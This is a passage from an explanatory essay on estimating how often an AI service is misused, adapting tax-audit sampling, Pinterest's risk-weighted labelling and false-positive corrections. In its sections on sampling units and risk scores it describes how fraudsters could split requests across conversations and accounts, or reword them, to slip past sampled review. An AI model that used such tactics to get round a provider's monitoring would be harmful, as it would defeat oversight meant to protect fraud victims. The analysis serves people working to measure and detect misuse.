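The random sample of 249,834 Claude conversations described earlier would measure a violation rate of 0.1% to within about 12% of its value. If the rate were 0.01%, the sample would contain about 25 violations, and the margin would grow to about 39%.

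The main cost is paying people to read the conversations. At five minutes each, 96,000 conversations would take 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Reading 960,000 in a year would take about 45 people. A language model could read them for much less money, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If 0.1% of conversations were violations, and the model caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand, about half of its flags would be false.

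Detecting a large change takes fewer cases than measuring a rate precisely. If misuse doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, samples of 25,000 conversations from before and after the change would show a statistically significant rise about four times in five. The provider would expect to find about 25 violations in the first sample and 50 in the second. Detecting change may be the more useful goal, since a provider deciding whether its safeguards are getting worse doesn't need to know the misuse rate to within 20%.

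A sample with no violations doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The usual practice is to report 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. On a service with a billion conversations a month, a million of them could contain misuse. To lower the limit to one in a million, the provider would have to examine three million conversations without finding a violation.

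The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n. If they recognise none, the limit is meaningless. Reviewers can easily miss every violation when the provider samples the wrong unit.

### What counts as one case

A tax agency usually samples individual returns, each covering one taxpayer for one year. An AI provider can sample messages, conversations, accounts, or groups of accounts that seem to belong to the same person or organisation.

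A single message is quick to read but often impossible to judge. "Make it sound more urgent" could refer to a charity appeal or a phishing email. A conversation usually shows what the user wanted written, though not always what it was for. An account shows how different tasks fit together but may contain thousands of conversations.

The misuse rate also depends on whether the audit counts accounts or conversations. Suppose 1% of accounts are used only for misuse, and each has ten times as many conversations as any other account. Then misuse makes up about 9% of conversations. Both figures are correct, but a company that published one without naming the unit could mislead readers by a factor of nine.

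Imagine a service with 100,000 accounts that have 100 conversations each, or ten million in total. A thousand of the accounts, 1%, belong to people running fake investment firms. In separate conversations, one of these people asks for the text of a brokerage website, a spreadsheet that sorts customers by age and savings, a polite email explaining that withdrawals take ten working days, and a letter asking a customer to pay tax on her gains before the firm can release them. An honest broker might ask for most of these things. Suppose that a reviewer would not call any one of the conversations a violation on its own. Someone who read them all would notice that the firm never invests any money, that it keeps delaying every withdrawal, and that the "tax" goes to the firm's own account.

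The provider draws 100,000 conversations at random. About 1,000 of them come from the fraudsters, and reviewers pass every one. Having found no misuse, the provider applies the 3/n rule and reports that at most 0.003% of conversations involve misuse. The true figure is 1%, more than 300 times higher. Drawing a million conversations would increase the error, because the provider would then report an upper limit of 0.0003%.

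Now suppose the provider instead draws 1,000 accounts and has reviewers read all 100 conversations in each. The amount of reading is the same, but the provider would find about ten fraudulent accounts and estimate a rate of 1%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise but roughly the right size. To get within 20% of the true rate, the provider would need to draw about 9,500 accounts and have reviewers read 950,000 conversations.

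Sampling whole accounts has a cost when the question really is about conversations. People tend to ask for the same sorts of things again and again, so the hundredth conversation from an account adds less information than one from a stranger. If the provider reads m conversations from each account, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

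Here ρ measures how similar conversations from the same account are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than conversations from different accounts, and 1 when they are identical. With 100 conversations per account and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 conversations would give about as much information as 9,200 independent ones.

Reviewers can't read every request from a business that sends millions of them, so the provider would have to draw the account and then sample requests within it. Sampling stretches of related work instead of scattered requests would give reviewers a better chance of seeing what the user is doing. A business account may also serve thousands of people through its own app, so the provider has to try to tell those people apart. If an API key is stolen, the provider also needs to separate the thief's requests from the customer's.

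Tax agencies have a milder version of this problem with income that passes through a partnership to its owners. An examiner who starts from one owner's return sees only part of the arrangement. GAO warns that the US tax gap estimate may understate this income because sophisticated noncompliance is hard to detect in audits.

Fraudsters can defeat account sampling by using more accounts. If the man with the fake firm spreads his 100 conversations over 20 accounts, each account contains only five and may look innocent. The provider would have to link the accounts, perhaps through payment cards, phone numbers or devices, and review them together.

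Linking also changes the weights. Suppose the provider draws 1% of accounts and then adds every account linked to them. A user with one account has a 1% chance of selection and a weight of 100. The man with 20 accounts enters the sample if the provider draws any of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. His weight should therefore be about 5.5. If the provider gave him a weight of 100, it would overcount operations like his by a factor of 18. If it misses some of the links, it may count one operation as several or fail to recognise it at all.

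## Combining random selection with selection by risk

In the earlier example, 1,000 targeted audits caught 600 violators and 1,000 random ones caught about 100, but only the random audits gave a sound estimate of the total. An agency can also combine the two methods by selecting returns at random, giving every return some chance of being picked and suspicious ones a higher chance, and then weighting the results to correct for the unequal chances.

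### Sampling in proportion to risk

The simplest version makes each return's inclusion probability proportional to its risk score:

πᵢ = n × sᵢ ÷ (sum of all the scores)

Here n is the number of audits and sᵢ is the predicted chance that return i contains a violation.

Suppose the scores divide the million returns into three bands. Violations appear in 60% of the 20,000 high-risk returns, 30% of the 180,000 medium-risk returns and 4.25% of the 800,000 low-risk returns, for a total of 100,000 violations. If the predictions are accurate, the formula sets each return's chance of selection at one hundredth of its chance of containing a violation. The table compares this design with some alternatives, assuming examiners make no mistakes.

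| How the agency picks 1,000 returns | Audits of high-, medium- and low-risk returns | Violations found | Margin of error for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely at random | 20, 180, 800 | 100 | 1.9 points |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 56, 353, 591 | 165 | 1.6 points |
| In proportion to risk | 120, 540, 340 | 248 | 1.9 points |
| In proportion to the square of risk | 290, 652, 58 | 372 | 4.2 points |
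| Most suspicious only | 1,000, 0, 0 | 600 | No valid estimate |

Sampling in proportion to risk finds two and a half times as many violations as purely random audits and gives an equally precise estimate. An agency that cared only about precision would sample roughly in proportion to the square root of risk.

Favoring suspicious returns more heavily soon makes the estimate less precise. When the agency samples in proportion to the square of risk, only 58 audits represent the 800,000 low-risk returns, and each violation found in those audits adds almost 14,000 to the estimated total. The estimate is still right on average, but it varies widely from one sample to the next.

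### A test on real tax returns

Researchers from Stanford, two other universities and the IRS tested designs like these on real tax data in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022). They used the National Research Program's random audits of returns for 2006 to 2014, between about 12,800 and 15,600 a year. Because IRS examiners had already audited all of these returns, the researchers could calculate how much extra tax any selection would have found and compare each estimate of the average with the true average.

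In each simulated year, a computer program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much extra tax an audit would produce. The model used 500 pieces of information, mostly figures the taxpayer had reported. Audit results arrived late, as they do in real life, so the choices for 2008 could draw only on audits of 2006 returns. The program therefore chose at random in the first two years. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the returns.

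They compared several ways of choosing:

- The greedy method takes the 600 returns with the highest predicted adjustments.
- The optimistic method adds a bonus to returns whose predictions are uncertain, in the hope of learning more from them.
- Epsilon-greedy picks a fixed share of the returns at random, 10% in the best-performing version, and takes the rest from the top of the ranking.
- Adaptive Bin Sampling, which the researchers invented, takes some returns from the top and draws the rest by a lottery that favours risky returns.

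The greedy and optimistic methods have no random sample to weight, so the researchers estimated the average adjustment by having the model predict the adjustment for every return, audited or not. For epsilon-greedy, they tried both this approach and using only its few random audits.

In the two best settings of Adaptive Bin Sampling, the program took 480 of the 600 returns from the top of the ranking. It then transformed the predictions for the remaining returns with a curve whose steepness the researchers could adjust. A flat curve makes the lottery nearly uniform, while a steep one concentrates it on risky returns. The program sorted the returns into bins with similar transformed scores. For each of the 120 remaining audits, it drew a bin, favouring bins with higher average scores, and then picked a return at random within that bin. This gives every return in a bin the same inclusion probability:

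inclusion probability = 120 × chance of drawing the bin ÷ number of returns in the bin

If a bin holds 5,000 returns and comes up in 10% of draws, each return in it has a 0.24% chance of selection, so each one audited represents about 417 returns. The top 480 returns were certain to be selected, so each represents only itself. The researchers also applied the audit programme's original weights, because it had deliberately oversampled high-income and business returns. They set a minimum chance of drawing each bin so that returns the program rated as safe would not have almost no chance of selection.

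| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
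| Adaptive Bin Sampling, tuned more for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, tuned more for precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Purely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and the differences between them may be due to chance. They differ much more in how accurately they estimate the total. The greedy method's estimates were off by 16% on average, because its model was trained mostly on suspicious returns and then used to make predictions about everyone. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut that bias to 6%.

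Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied a lot. In the more precise setting, their standard deviation was 1.7 times that of purely random audits, which is fairly good for a method that made only 120 random draws. Epsilon-greedy with a 20% random share also makes about 120, but it brought in less revenue ($38.7 million), and estimates from its random draws alone had a higher standard deviation (29.9%).

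A slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Taking bias and random variation together, the typical error was 26.8% for the more precise setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 10.5% for epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate. On these data, the slightly biased method would have given a more accurate estimate in most years. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, and there is a good case for that view. They could measure the bias only because they knew the true value, which a real agency wouldn't. An agency can also reduce random error by auditing more returns or averaging several years, but a bias can remain.

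The simulation was easier than the real task in some ways. The program audited about 5% of the returns available to it, a far larger share than the IRS audits at random. The researchers assumed that every audit costs the same, treated the examiners' findings as correct, and did not model how taxpayers might change their behaviour after learning how the agency chooses whom to audit. The results support the basic approach, but the exact trade-off between revenue and precision would differ in a national programme.

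### The redesigned IRS sample

The IRS began using AI models to choose returns for its research audits for tax year 2019. It audited about 8,000 returns for that year, half chosen in the traditional way and half with the models. The models predict each return's risk of noncompliance and the likely change in tax. Staff use these predictions to draw two samples, which GAO describes in its review of the tax gap estimates.

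AI Sample 1 contains 1,500 returns. To draw it, the IRS groups returns by how much an audit might teach it about kinds of noncompliance that are new or that recent research audits haven't covered. It then selects at random within each group, and every return has some chance of selection. For AI Sample 2, which contains 2,500 returns, the IRS re-sorts the remaining returns and selects those more likely to produce a large change in tax. It drew only Sample 1 for tax year 2020 because of a pandemic backlog, and drew both samples again for 2021.

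The two samples resemble Adaptive Bin Sampling in that one group of audits is meant to represent the population and the other to find unpaid tax. Audits in AI Sample 2 can represent other returns only if each return had a known chance of selection. If they can't, three years of the new design provide 4,500 returns for estimating the whole population, compared with about 39,000 under the design that the IRS used until 2015. All else being equal, the margin of error would be almost three times as wide. Better grouping of the returns might recover some of the lost precision.

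IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples will make the tax gap estimate less certain and may cause problems with particular types of income or tax credit. The research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The redesigned sample has had fewer than 500. To make up for this, the IRS is looking for ways to combine its research audits with its operational audits, which brings back selection bias.

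GAO found that the IRS had documented its AI models badly, though it didn't object to the use of AI. No set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. A draft left out how the IRS had set the risk levels that the models use to categorise returns, and the finished documents told staff to split the data before running the models but didn't explain how to split it. These gaps are a bigger problem for a research sample than for ordinary audit selection, because the weights depend on how the models grouped the returns, and someone who can't reconstruct the groups may be unable to check the estimate.

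GAO also criticised the IRS for abandoning the traditional sample after running it alongside the new one for one year, without a plan for evaluating the new sample or any targets for it to meet. Officials replied that the redesign was a pilot and that they wanted to see the results for 2019 first.

The IRS has since fixed most of the documentation. GAO lists three of its recommendations on the redesign as implemented, after changes the IRS made between October 2024 and August 2025. Two others are only partly addressed. Work on a process for validating the models was on hold in May 2025 because of competing priorities. The agency's research division has also lost 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time, according to FedScoop, although the IRS rehired some.

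The IRS has had an evaluation plan since October 2024. Its criteria include how many audits lead to no change in tax, how large the changes are in the others, and how well the models predicted the no-change audits. These mostly measure how well the sample finds noncompliance. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, the greedy method had the lowest no-change rate and found the most tax, but its estimates were the most biased. The IRS could run a more useful test with its 2019 data by checking whether AI Sample 1 and the 4,000 traditional audits give similar estimates of noncompliance. The plan mentions another approach, still in development, that might make a similar comparison.

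A new tax gap estimate would give outsiders more information, but the Trump administration has delayed the one due in autumn 2025, according to New York Times reporting cited in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026).

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Henderson and colleagues suggest that online platforms could use the same approach to remove the worst content while estimating how much remains. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing service, already uses for the estimation part. This system is probably the closest existing counterpart to what an AI provider would need.

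Pinterest measures the share of views on a given day that went to content breaking a particular policy. An image that a million people saw therefore counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw. Each image's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The small constant ε gives an image some chance of being selected even if its score is close to zero. Images with no score, which are often new, get the day's median score.

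Pinterest then corrects for the unequal chances. Because an image's views raise both its chance of selection and its importance in the result, they cancel out, and the estimate simplifies to:

prevalence = sum of [yᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + ε)] ÷ sum of [1 ÷ (sᵢ + ε)]

Both sums run over the sampled images, and yᵢ is 1 if image i breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If we ignore ε, an image with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 2, and one with a score of 0.01 has a weight of 100. The risk score affects which images Pinterest examines, but not whether an image is labeled a violation. A language model labels the images using a written policy, and people check a random sample of its labels.

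The system has run every day for more than a year. Typical settings use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The system alerts a member of staff if the weekly figure changes by more than the detectable amount. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports from users.

Pinterest found 6 to 11.4 times as many violations per label when it used the risk score as when it sampled by views alone. The gain in precision is probably smaller, since violations with high scores carry little weight in the estimate. In a simulation with 300,000 invented images, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%, almost fourfold. It also made the 95% range for the estimate 46% narrower, which would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels without the score.

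Relying too heavily on the score made the simulation's estimates less precise. With the score raised to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few very large weights dominated each estimate. Making the score less accurate widened the range by only 63% in the worst case, and the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

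Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can judge the method but not the results.

### What changes with private conversations

Pinterest's method is efficient partly because a few images receive a large share of the views, so one label for a popular image classifies many views. Usually only one person sees a conversation with an AI model, so a reviewer who reads it learns little about any others. An AI provider could give busier accounts a higher chance of selection, but it would still have to examine many conversations from each one.

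Privacy is also a much bigger issue for AI conversations than for Pinterest, whose labelling model sees images and their descriptions without the identity of the user. People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and employers, often with names, and removing the account number from such a conversation does little to hide who wrote it. Sampling by risk helps because reviewers find the same number of violations while reading fewer innocent conversations. But a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist writing about a kidnapping will get high risk scores, so a stranger is more likely to read their conversations.

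Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and takes no action against the content or users in the sample. An AI provider that found a serious plan to hurt someone could hardly ignore it, but if it acted, users might reasonably see the measurement programme as another form of enforcement.

Risk scores may also miss more misuse on an AI service than on Pinterest. Images on Pinterest do harm only when people see them, and some viewers will report them. Someone who uses an AI model to prepare a fraud needs no audience on the service, and can keep rewording requests until they look ordinary. A provider should therefore expect some of the worst misuse of its models to have low scores.

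### When the risk score misses a new kind of misuse

Suppose an AI company handles just over 10 million conversations a week and wants to know how many involve fraud. Its classifier gives high scores to 50,000 of them, and 10,000 of these are fraud, mostly phishing emails. Criminals have also started using the service to write letters that ask small charities to update a supplier's bank details. The letters look like ordinary bookkeeping, so all 5,000 of these conversations are among the 10 million with low scores. The true total is 15,000. Assume that reviewers judge every conversation they read correctly.

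If the provider samples only high-scoring conversations, it will estimate about 10,000 cases. With 10,000 reviews, the margin of error would be only about 350, but the estimate would still be about 10,000 if the letters became ten times as common.

Now suppose the provider sets a minimum inclusion probability of 1 in 5,000. It reviews 10,000 of the high-scoring conversations, each with a weight of 5, and 2,000 of the low-scoring ones, each with a weight of 5,000. It will find about 2,000 ordinary frauds, which represent 10,000. On average it will also find one of the letters, which represents 5,000. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but any single week can be far off:

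| Letters found in the week | Chance | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 15,000 |
| 2 | 18% | 20,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 25,000 or more |

Finding one more letter raises the estimate as much as finding 1,000 more phishing emails. A manager who sees estimated fraud rise by half because of one conversation will suspect a mistake, and may want to discard the case or cap its weight. Capping the weight at 1,000 would make the weekly estimates much steadier, but they would average 11,000 instead of 15,000. Combining several weeks of results is better, because the chance of finding no letters in four weeks is about 2%. If the letters became ten times as common, the provider would find about ten a week and notice quickly.

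A minimum probability can be above zero and still be too low to be useful. Suppose the provider reviewed only one low-scoring conversation a week. Its estimate would still be unbiased, but it would be 10,000 cases nearly every week and more than 10 million about once in 38 years, when the provider happened to find a letter. If the minimum were raised to 1 in 500, the provider would find about ten letters in a typical week, each with a weight of 500, but it would have to review 18,000 more conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

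When one case has a very large weight, someone should check it carefully. Pinterest sends the violations that most affect an estimate to policy experts before it accepts a sudden rise as real. If the same popular image keeps appearing, the experts decide whether it is a false alarm, an unclear part of the policy or a new threat. The AI provider could do the same with its letter, then search for similar conversations and retrain the classifier to recognise them. In later weeks, such letters would get high scores and a weight of 5. The letter already found must keep its weight of 5,000, because its chance of selection was 1 in 5,000 when the provider drew the sample.

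## Correcting for violations that the examiner misses

Tax examiners often get cases wrong, a possibility that the examples so far have mostly left out. For example, a hairdresser who takes cash and keeps no record of it may get through even a thorough audit, and the agency will then count her as honest.

The IRS uses detection-controlled estimation to correct for violations that examiners miss. This statistical model jointly estimates violations and the examiners' chance of finding them. According to GAO, what examiners found implied $145 billion a year of individual underreporting for tax years 2014 to 2016, and the model raised this estimate to $278 billion. The extra $133 billion is more than a quarter of the gross tax gap for those years.

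| Source of underreporting | Before the correction | After the correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors (people running unincorporated businesses) | $34 billion | $80 billion | 135% |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | $6 billion | $25 billion | 317% |
| Capital gains | $4 billion | $18 billion | 350% |
| Credits | $38 billion | $42 billion | 11% |
| Deductions | $20 billion | $22 billion | 10% |
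| All individual underreporting | $145 billion | $278 billion | 92% |

The IRS uses the model to add income that examiners missed, so its estimates for credits and deductions stay close to what the examiners found.

### What a clean audit means

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed the method in the late 1980s. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), he applied it to 2,267 audits of 1982 returns and 3,050 audits of 1985 returns, all from the old line-by-line programme.

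In the simplest version of the model, a return has a probability p of containing a violation, and the examiner has a probability q of finding it if it is there. The examiner reports a violation with probability p × q. A clean result can come about in two ways, because the taxpayer was honest or because the examiner missed something:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 1 − pq

Suppose examiners audit 100 returns, 60 of which contain violations, and they detect violations in half of those 60. They will find violations in 30 returns and none in the other 70. Of those 70, 40 contain no violations and 30 contain violations that the examiners missed.

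In practice, examiners often find part of what someone hid, so Feinstein's full model deals in amounts:

amount hidden = xβ + ε, or zero if this is negative

share found = zγ + u, or 0 if this is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1

Here x stands for facts about the taxpayer, such as income, age and whether they own a business, and z for facts about the audit, such as who did it and how complicated the return was. The weights β and γ measure how much each fact matters. The terms ε and u are random and follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ and τ. The likelihood of a clean result has the same form as before:

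1 − Φ(xβ/σ) × Φ(zγ/τ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the first Φ is the chance that the taxpayer hid anything and the second is the chance that the examiner found at least some of it. If the examiner finds $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden exactly $1,000, or $2,000 of which the examiner found half, or $10,000 of which the examiner found a tenth. The model adds up the probabilities of all such cases. A computer then searches for the weights and standard deviations that make the full set of audit results most likely.

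Feinstein concluded that examiners found about half of all evasion in both 1982 and 1985. To estimate total evasion, one would multiply detected evasion by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with a 90% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

### How audits can reveal what audits missed

Information about missed violations comes from differences between examiners. In each year of Feinstein's data, 43 examiners did at least 15 audits. Some found evasion in a quarter of their cases and others in more than 90%.

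Imagine two examiners who each audit a large random batch of returns. One finds violations in 30% of them and the other in 15%. Since the batches are alike, the better examiner must be finding twice as large a share of the violations. Unfortunately, this doesn't tell us what either share is:

| True violation rate | Share found by the better examiner | Share found by the weaker examiner |
|---|---|---|
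| 30% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 25% |

The audit results are the same in all three rows. As Feinstein points out, the data show only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate, so a given number of detected violations could result from frequent evasion and poor detection or from rare evasion and good detection.

The level has to come from something else. In effect, the model identifies the best examiners, assigns them a high detection rate, and measures everyone else against them. The IRS describes the result as an estimate of what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. That examiner's detection rate depends on the assumed shapes of the bell curves, and it ranged from about 75% to over 90% across Feinstein's models. In the example above, the true violation rate would be 33% if the best examiner finds 90% of violations, and 40% if the best examiner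 finds 75%.

The method also needs examiners to have comparable caseloads. If a supervisor gives the most suspicious returns to the best examiner, that examiner will find more violations partly because those returns contain more. The model can adjust for facts recorded in the data, but not for a supervisor's unrecorded suspicions.

Some of Feinstein's results suggest that the model did not work well. Senior examiners appeared to find less than junior ones in 1982 (37% against 50%) and much more in 1985 (52% against 34%). Senior examiners may have improved, but that is a very large reversal in three years. When Feinstein modelled income and deductions separately, examiners seemed slightly worse at spotting false deductions than hidden income, although deductions usually leave a paper trail. Assuming instead that examiners caught every false deduction raised the 1985 multiplier from 1.96 to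 2.77. The bell curve for evasion also fitted the data badly, probably because a few people hide very large amounts.

The best evidence for the method is that its estimate roughly matched an earlier one made in a completely different way. In a study of 1976 returns, examiners worked without the forms that employers and banks send in, and the IRS then compared the forms with what the examiners had found. The examiners had missed $2.28 of the unreported income shown on the forms for every dollar of it they had detected. The IRS had been using multipliers of up to 3.28 from this study, along with smaller ones for other items. For people who filed 1982 returns, the estimated gap was $47 billion with Feinstein's method and $46.2 billion with the older one.

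The close match is somewhat reassuring, but it is partly luck, since the multiplier ranges from 1.6 to 2.4. The 1976 study could also check only income that someone else had reported, so it missed cash like the hairdresser's.

### How the IRS applies the correction

The IRS first used the method in its estimates for 2001, after hiring Feinstein and another economist, Brian Erard, to extend it from whole returns to separate kinds of income. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) uses one equation for the chance that a taxpayer misreported a kind of income, another for the amount, and a third for detection. The detection equation includes the examiner's job type and experience, plus a separate term for each examiner who has audited enough returns with that kind of income, typically at least 15.

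Few examiners see many returns with the rarer kinds of income, so the IRS pooled audits of returns from 2011 to 2015 and used a single detection equation for capital gains, rents, partnership income and several other items. This is a compromise, because spotting a false rental loss and tracing money through a partnership take quite different skills.

The model gives most returns some chance of containing income that the examiner missed. The IRS uses these chances to simulate which returns hide income, rather than spreading small amounts over all of them. It runs the simulation ten times. If a return has a 5% chance of hiding $20,000, each run has a 5% chance of adding the full $20,000 to it. This produces a realistic pattern of evasion, with most people hiding nothing and some hiding a lot. But the choice of returns is random, so the agency can't use the results to decide whom to pursue.

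### Objections to the best examiner

Several outsiders GAO interviewed cited a 2022 paper, *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray*, by Daniel Hemel, Janet Holtzblatt and Steve Rosenthal. The paper gives reasons why the correction could be too large or too small. IRS officials accepted that they don't know which.

The correction will be too small if every examiner misses the same thing, because the hypothetical best examiner is only as good as the real ones. If nobody on the staff can recognise a certain scheme, the audits won't record it, and comparing examiners won't reveal it. The IRS says that the method depends largely on what its top examiners can detect, and it worries most about offshore accounts and income that passes through partnerships.

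A pilot study suggests that such blind spots exist. The IRS had two groups independently review returns with more than $30 million of income. One group came from the division that does the random audits, and the other specialised in very wealthy taxpayers. Officials told GAO that the specialists generally identified different potential problems from the first group. If the division's examiners usually overlook those problems, the correction omits them too.

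The opposite error occurs when examiners report violations that aren't there. Feinstein's model assumes that this never happens, which the paper says fits IRS "folklore", and the IRS still assumes that its examiners' adjustments are correct. Suppose 20% of returns contain violations and most examiners find them all, but one overzealous examiner also disallows legitimate deductions and reports violations in 30% of cases. The model will treat this examiner as the best and everyone else as having missed a third of the violations. It will then raise the estimate to 30%, which is 1.5 times the true rate. Tax law is unclear in places, so an examiner who rules against the taxpayer on every doubtful point can be hard to distinguish from one who is good at finding violations.

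IRS officials replied that the method is reasonable and the best available, but hard to test in the field because the agency can't audit the same taxpayer twice. GAO accepted that field testing might not be feasible but wanted easier checks, such as whether the estimated misses depend on examiners' experience or pay grade, and whether they stay consistent over time. It also found that officials in the division that conducts the audits were unfamiliar with the method. That is hard to excuse, given that the model implies their examiners miss nearly half of all individual underreporting.

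The smaller research samples described earlier will make the correction harder. If the sample fell from 14,000 returns to 4,000 and the work was spread in the same way, an examiner who once had 15 suitable returns would have about four. The officials said they may have to supplement the samples with older research audits or operational audits.

The IRS told GAO in July 2025 that it was working on a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a tax gap publication due in summer 2026. No new estimate had appeared by that November.

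Dropping the correction would be a mistake because it would mean assuming that examiners find everything, which the 1976 study rules out. But the $133 billion the correction adds is much less certain than the $145 billion that comes from what examiners found.

### Why false positives matter more for rare misuse

An AI provider could meet some of the method's requirements better than the IRS does. It could assign conversations to reviewers at random, so that no reviewer tends to get harder cases than the others. But a provider would probably have one language model label most of the conversations, and then there would be no differences between examiners to learn from.

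Detection-controlled estimation could use several models as examiners, but it would have difficulty distinguishing a more skilled model from a stricter one. Dobi and colleagues compared AI models with a single trained but non-expert human reviewer on Pinterest content. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was 4 percentage points higher than the human's, but its false positive rate was also 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate was 14 points lower than the human's, and its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower. The estimate would be based only on how much each model flagged, so it would treat Gemini as the better examiner because it flagged more.

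For rare misuse, the assumption that examiners never make false accusations is untenable. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the classifier's detection rate and f its false positive rate. The classifier correctly flags a share r of the violations, which are a share θ of all conversations. It wrongly flags a share f of the innocent conversations, which are a share 1 − θ. Adding these gives:

observed rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

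If the prevalence of violations is 0.1%, a million conversations contain 1,000 violations. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 900 of them, along with 999 of the 999,000 innocent conversations. Of these 1,899 flags, 53% are false, and the observed rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate.

The same classifier would be excellent at measuring something common:

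| True prevalence | Observed rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 10% too low |
| 1% | 1.0% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 90% too high |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times the true rate |

The top row uses the rate at which small British companies understate their tax. At that rate, misses are the main problem and false positives hardly matter. With this classifier, the two kinds of error cancel out at a prevalence of about 1%. Below that, false positives outnumber misses, and most serious misuse is probably far rarer than 1%.

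If the provider knows r and f, it can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (observed rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

But the provider has to know the false positive rate very precisely. The next table keeps the observed rate at 0.19% and the detection rate at 90%, and varies only the provider's estimate of the false positive rate.

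| False positive rate the provider assumes | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21% |
| 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 0.2% | Below zero |

A mistake about the detection rate distorts the estimate far less. If the provider believes the rate is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.11%.

Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate, which shows where the uncertainty comes from:

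variance of θ ≈ [variance of observed rate + θ² × variance of r + (1 − θ)² × variance of f] ÷ (r − f)²

When violations are rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to one, so the estimate's margin of error includes almost none of the uncertainty about r but nearly all of the uncertainty about f. If the provider measures r on 500 known violations and f on 96,000 conversations it knows to be innocent, uncertainty about r adds a margin of only 0.003 percentage points to the estimate. Uncertainty about f adds 0.022 points, more than a fifth of the prevalence.

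Both rates must also be measured on conversations that represent real traffic. If the provider tests its classifier only on recipes and phishing emails, it will do very well because the two are easy to tell apart. Real traffic also includes crime novelists and fraud investigators, whose legitimate conversations can look like misuse. Pinterest's human checks avoid this problem because they cover a random part of the daily sample. The company normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction when false positives exceed about a tenth of what it measures or when the gap between the model and human reviewers grows too large.

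Human labels contain errors too. On content that policy experts had already judged, a majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a combined measure of catching violations and avoiding false alarms. A provider that treats one reviewer's labels as the truth will count some of that reviewer's mistakes as classifier errors.

A simpler way to handle false positives is to have careful reviewers read everything the classifier flags. At five minutes each, 1,899 flags would take about 160 hours. If the reviewers get them all right, they will confirm 900 violations, and the provider can divide by the 90% detection rate to estimate the total at 1,000.

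The provider must still measure the detection rate, and here it faces the tax agency's problem again. The 100 missed violations are among 998,101 unflagged conversations, so someone who read 10,000 of these at random would find about one. Two other checks, which tax agencies can seldom use, can measure the detection rate with much less reading.

### Having two reviewers examine the same cases

The IRS can't put a taxpayer through two audits to see whether the second examiner finds more, but an AI provider can have two people read the same stored conversation without involving the user. The second reading does expose the conversation to another stranger.

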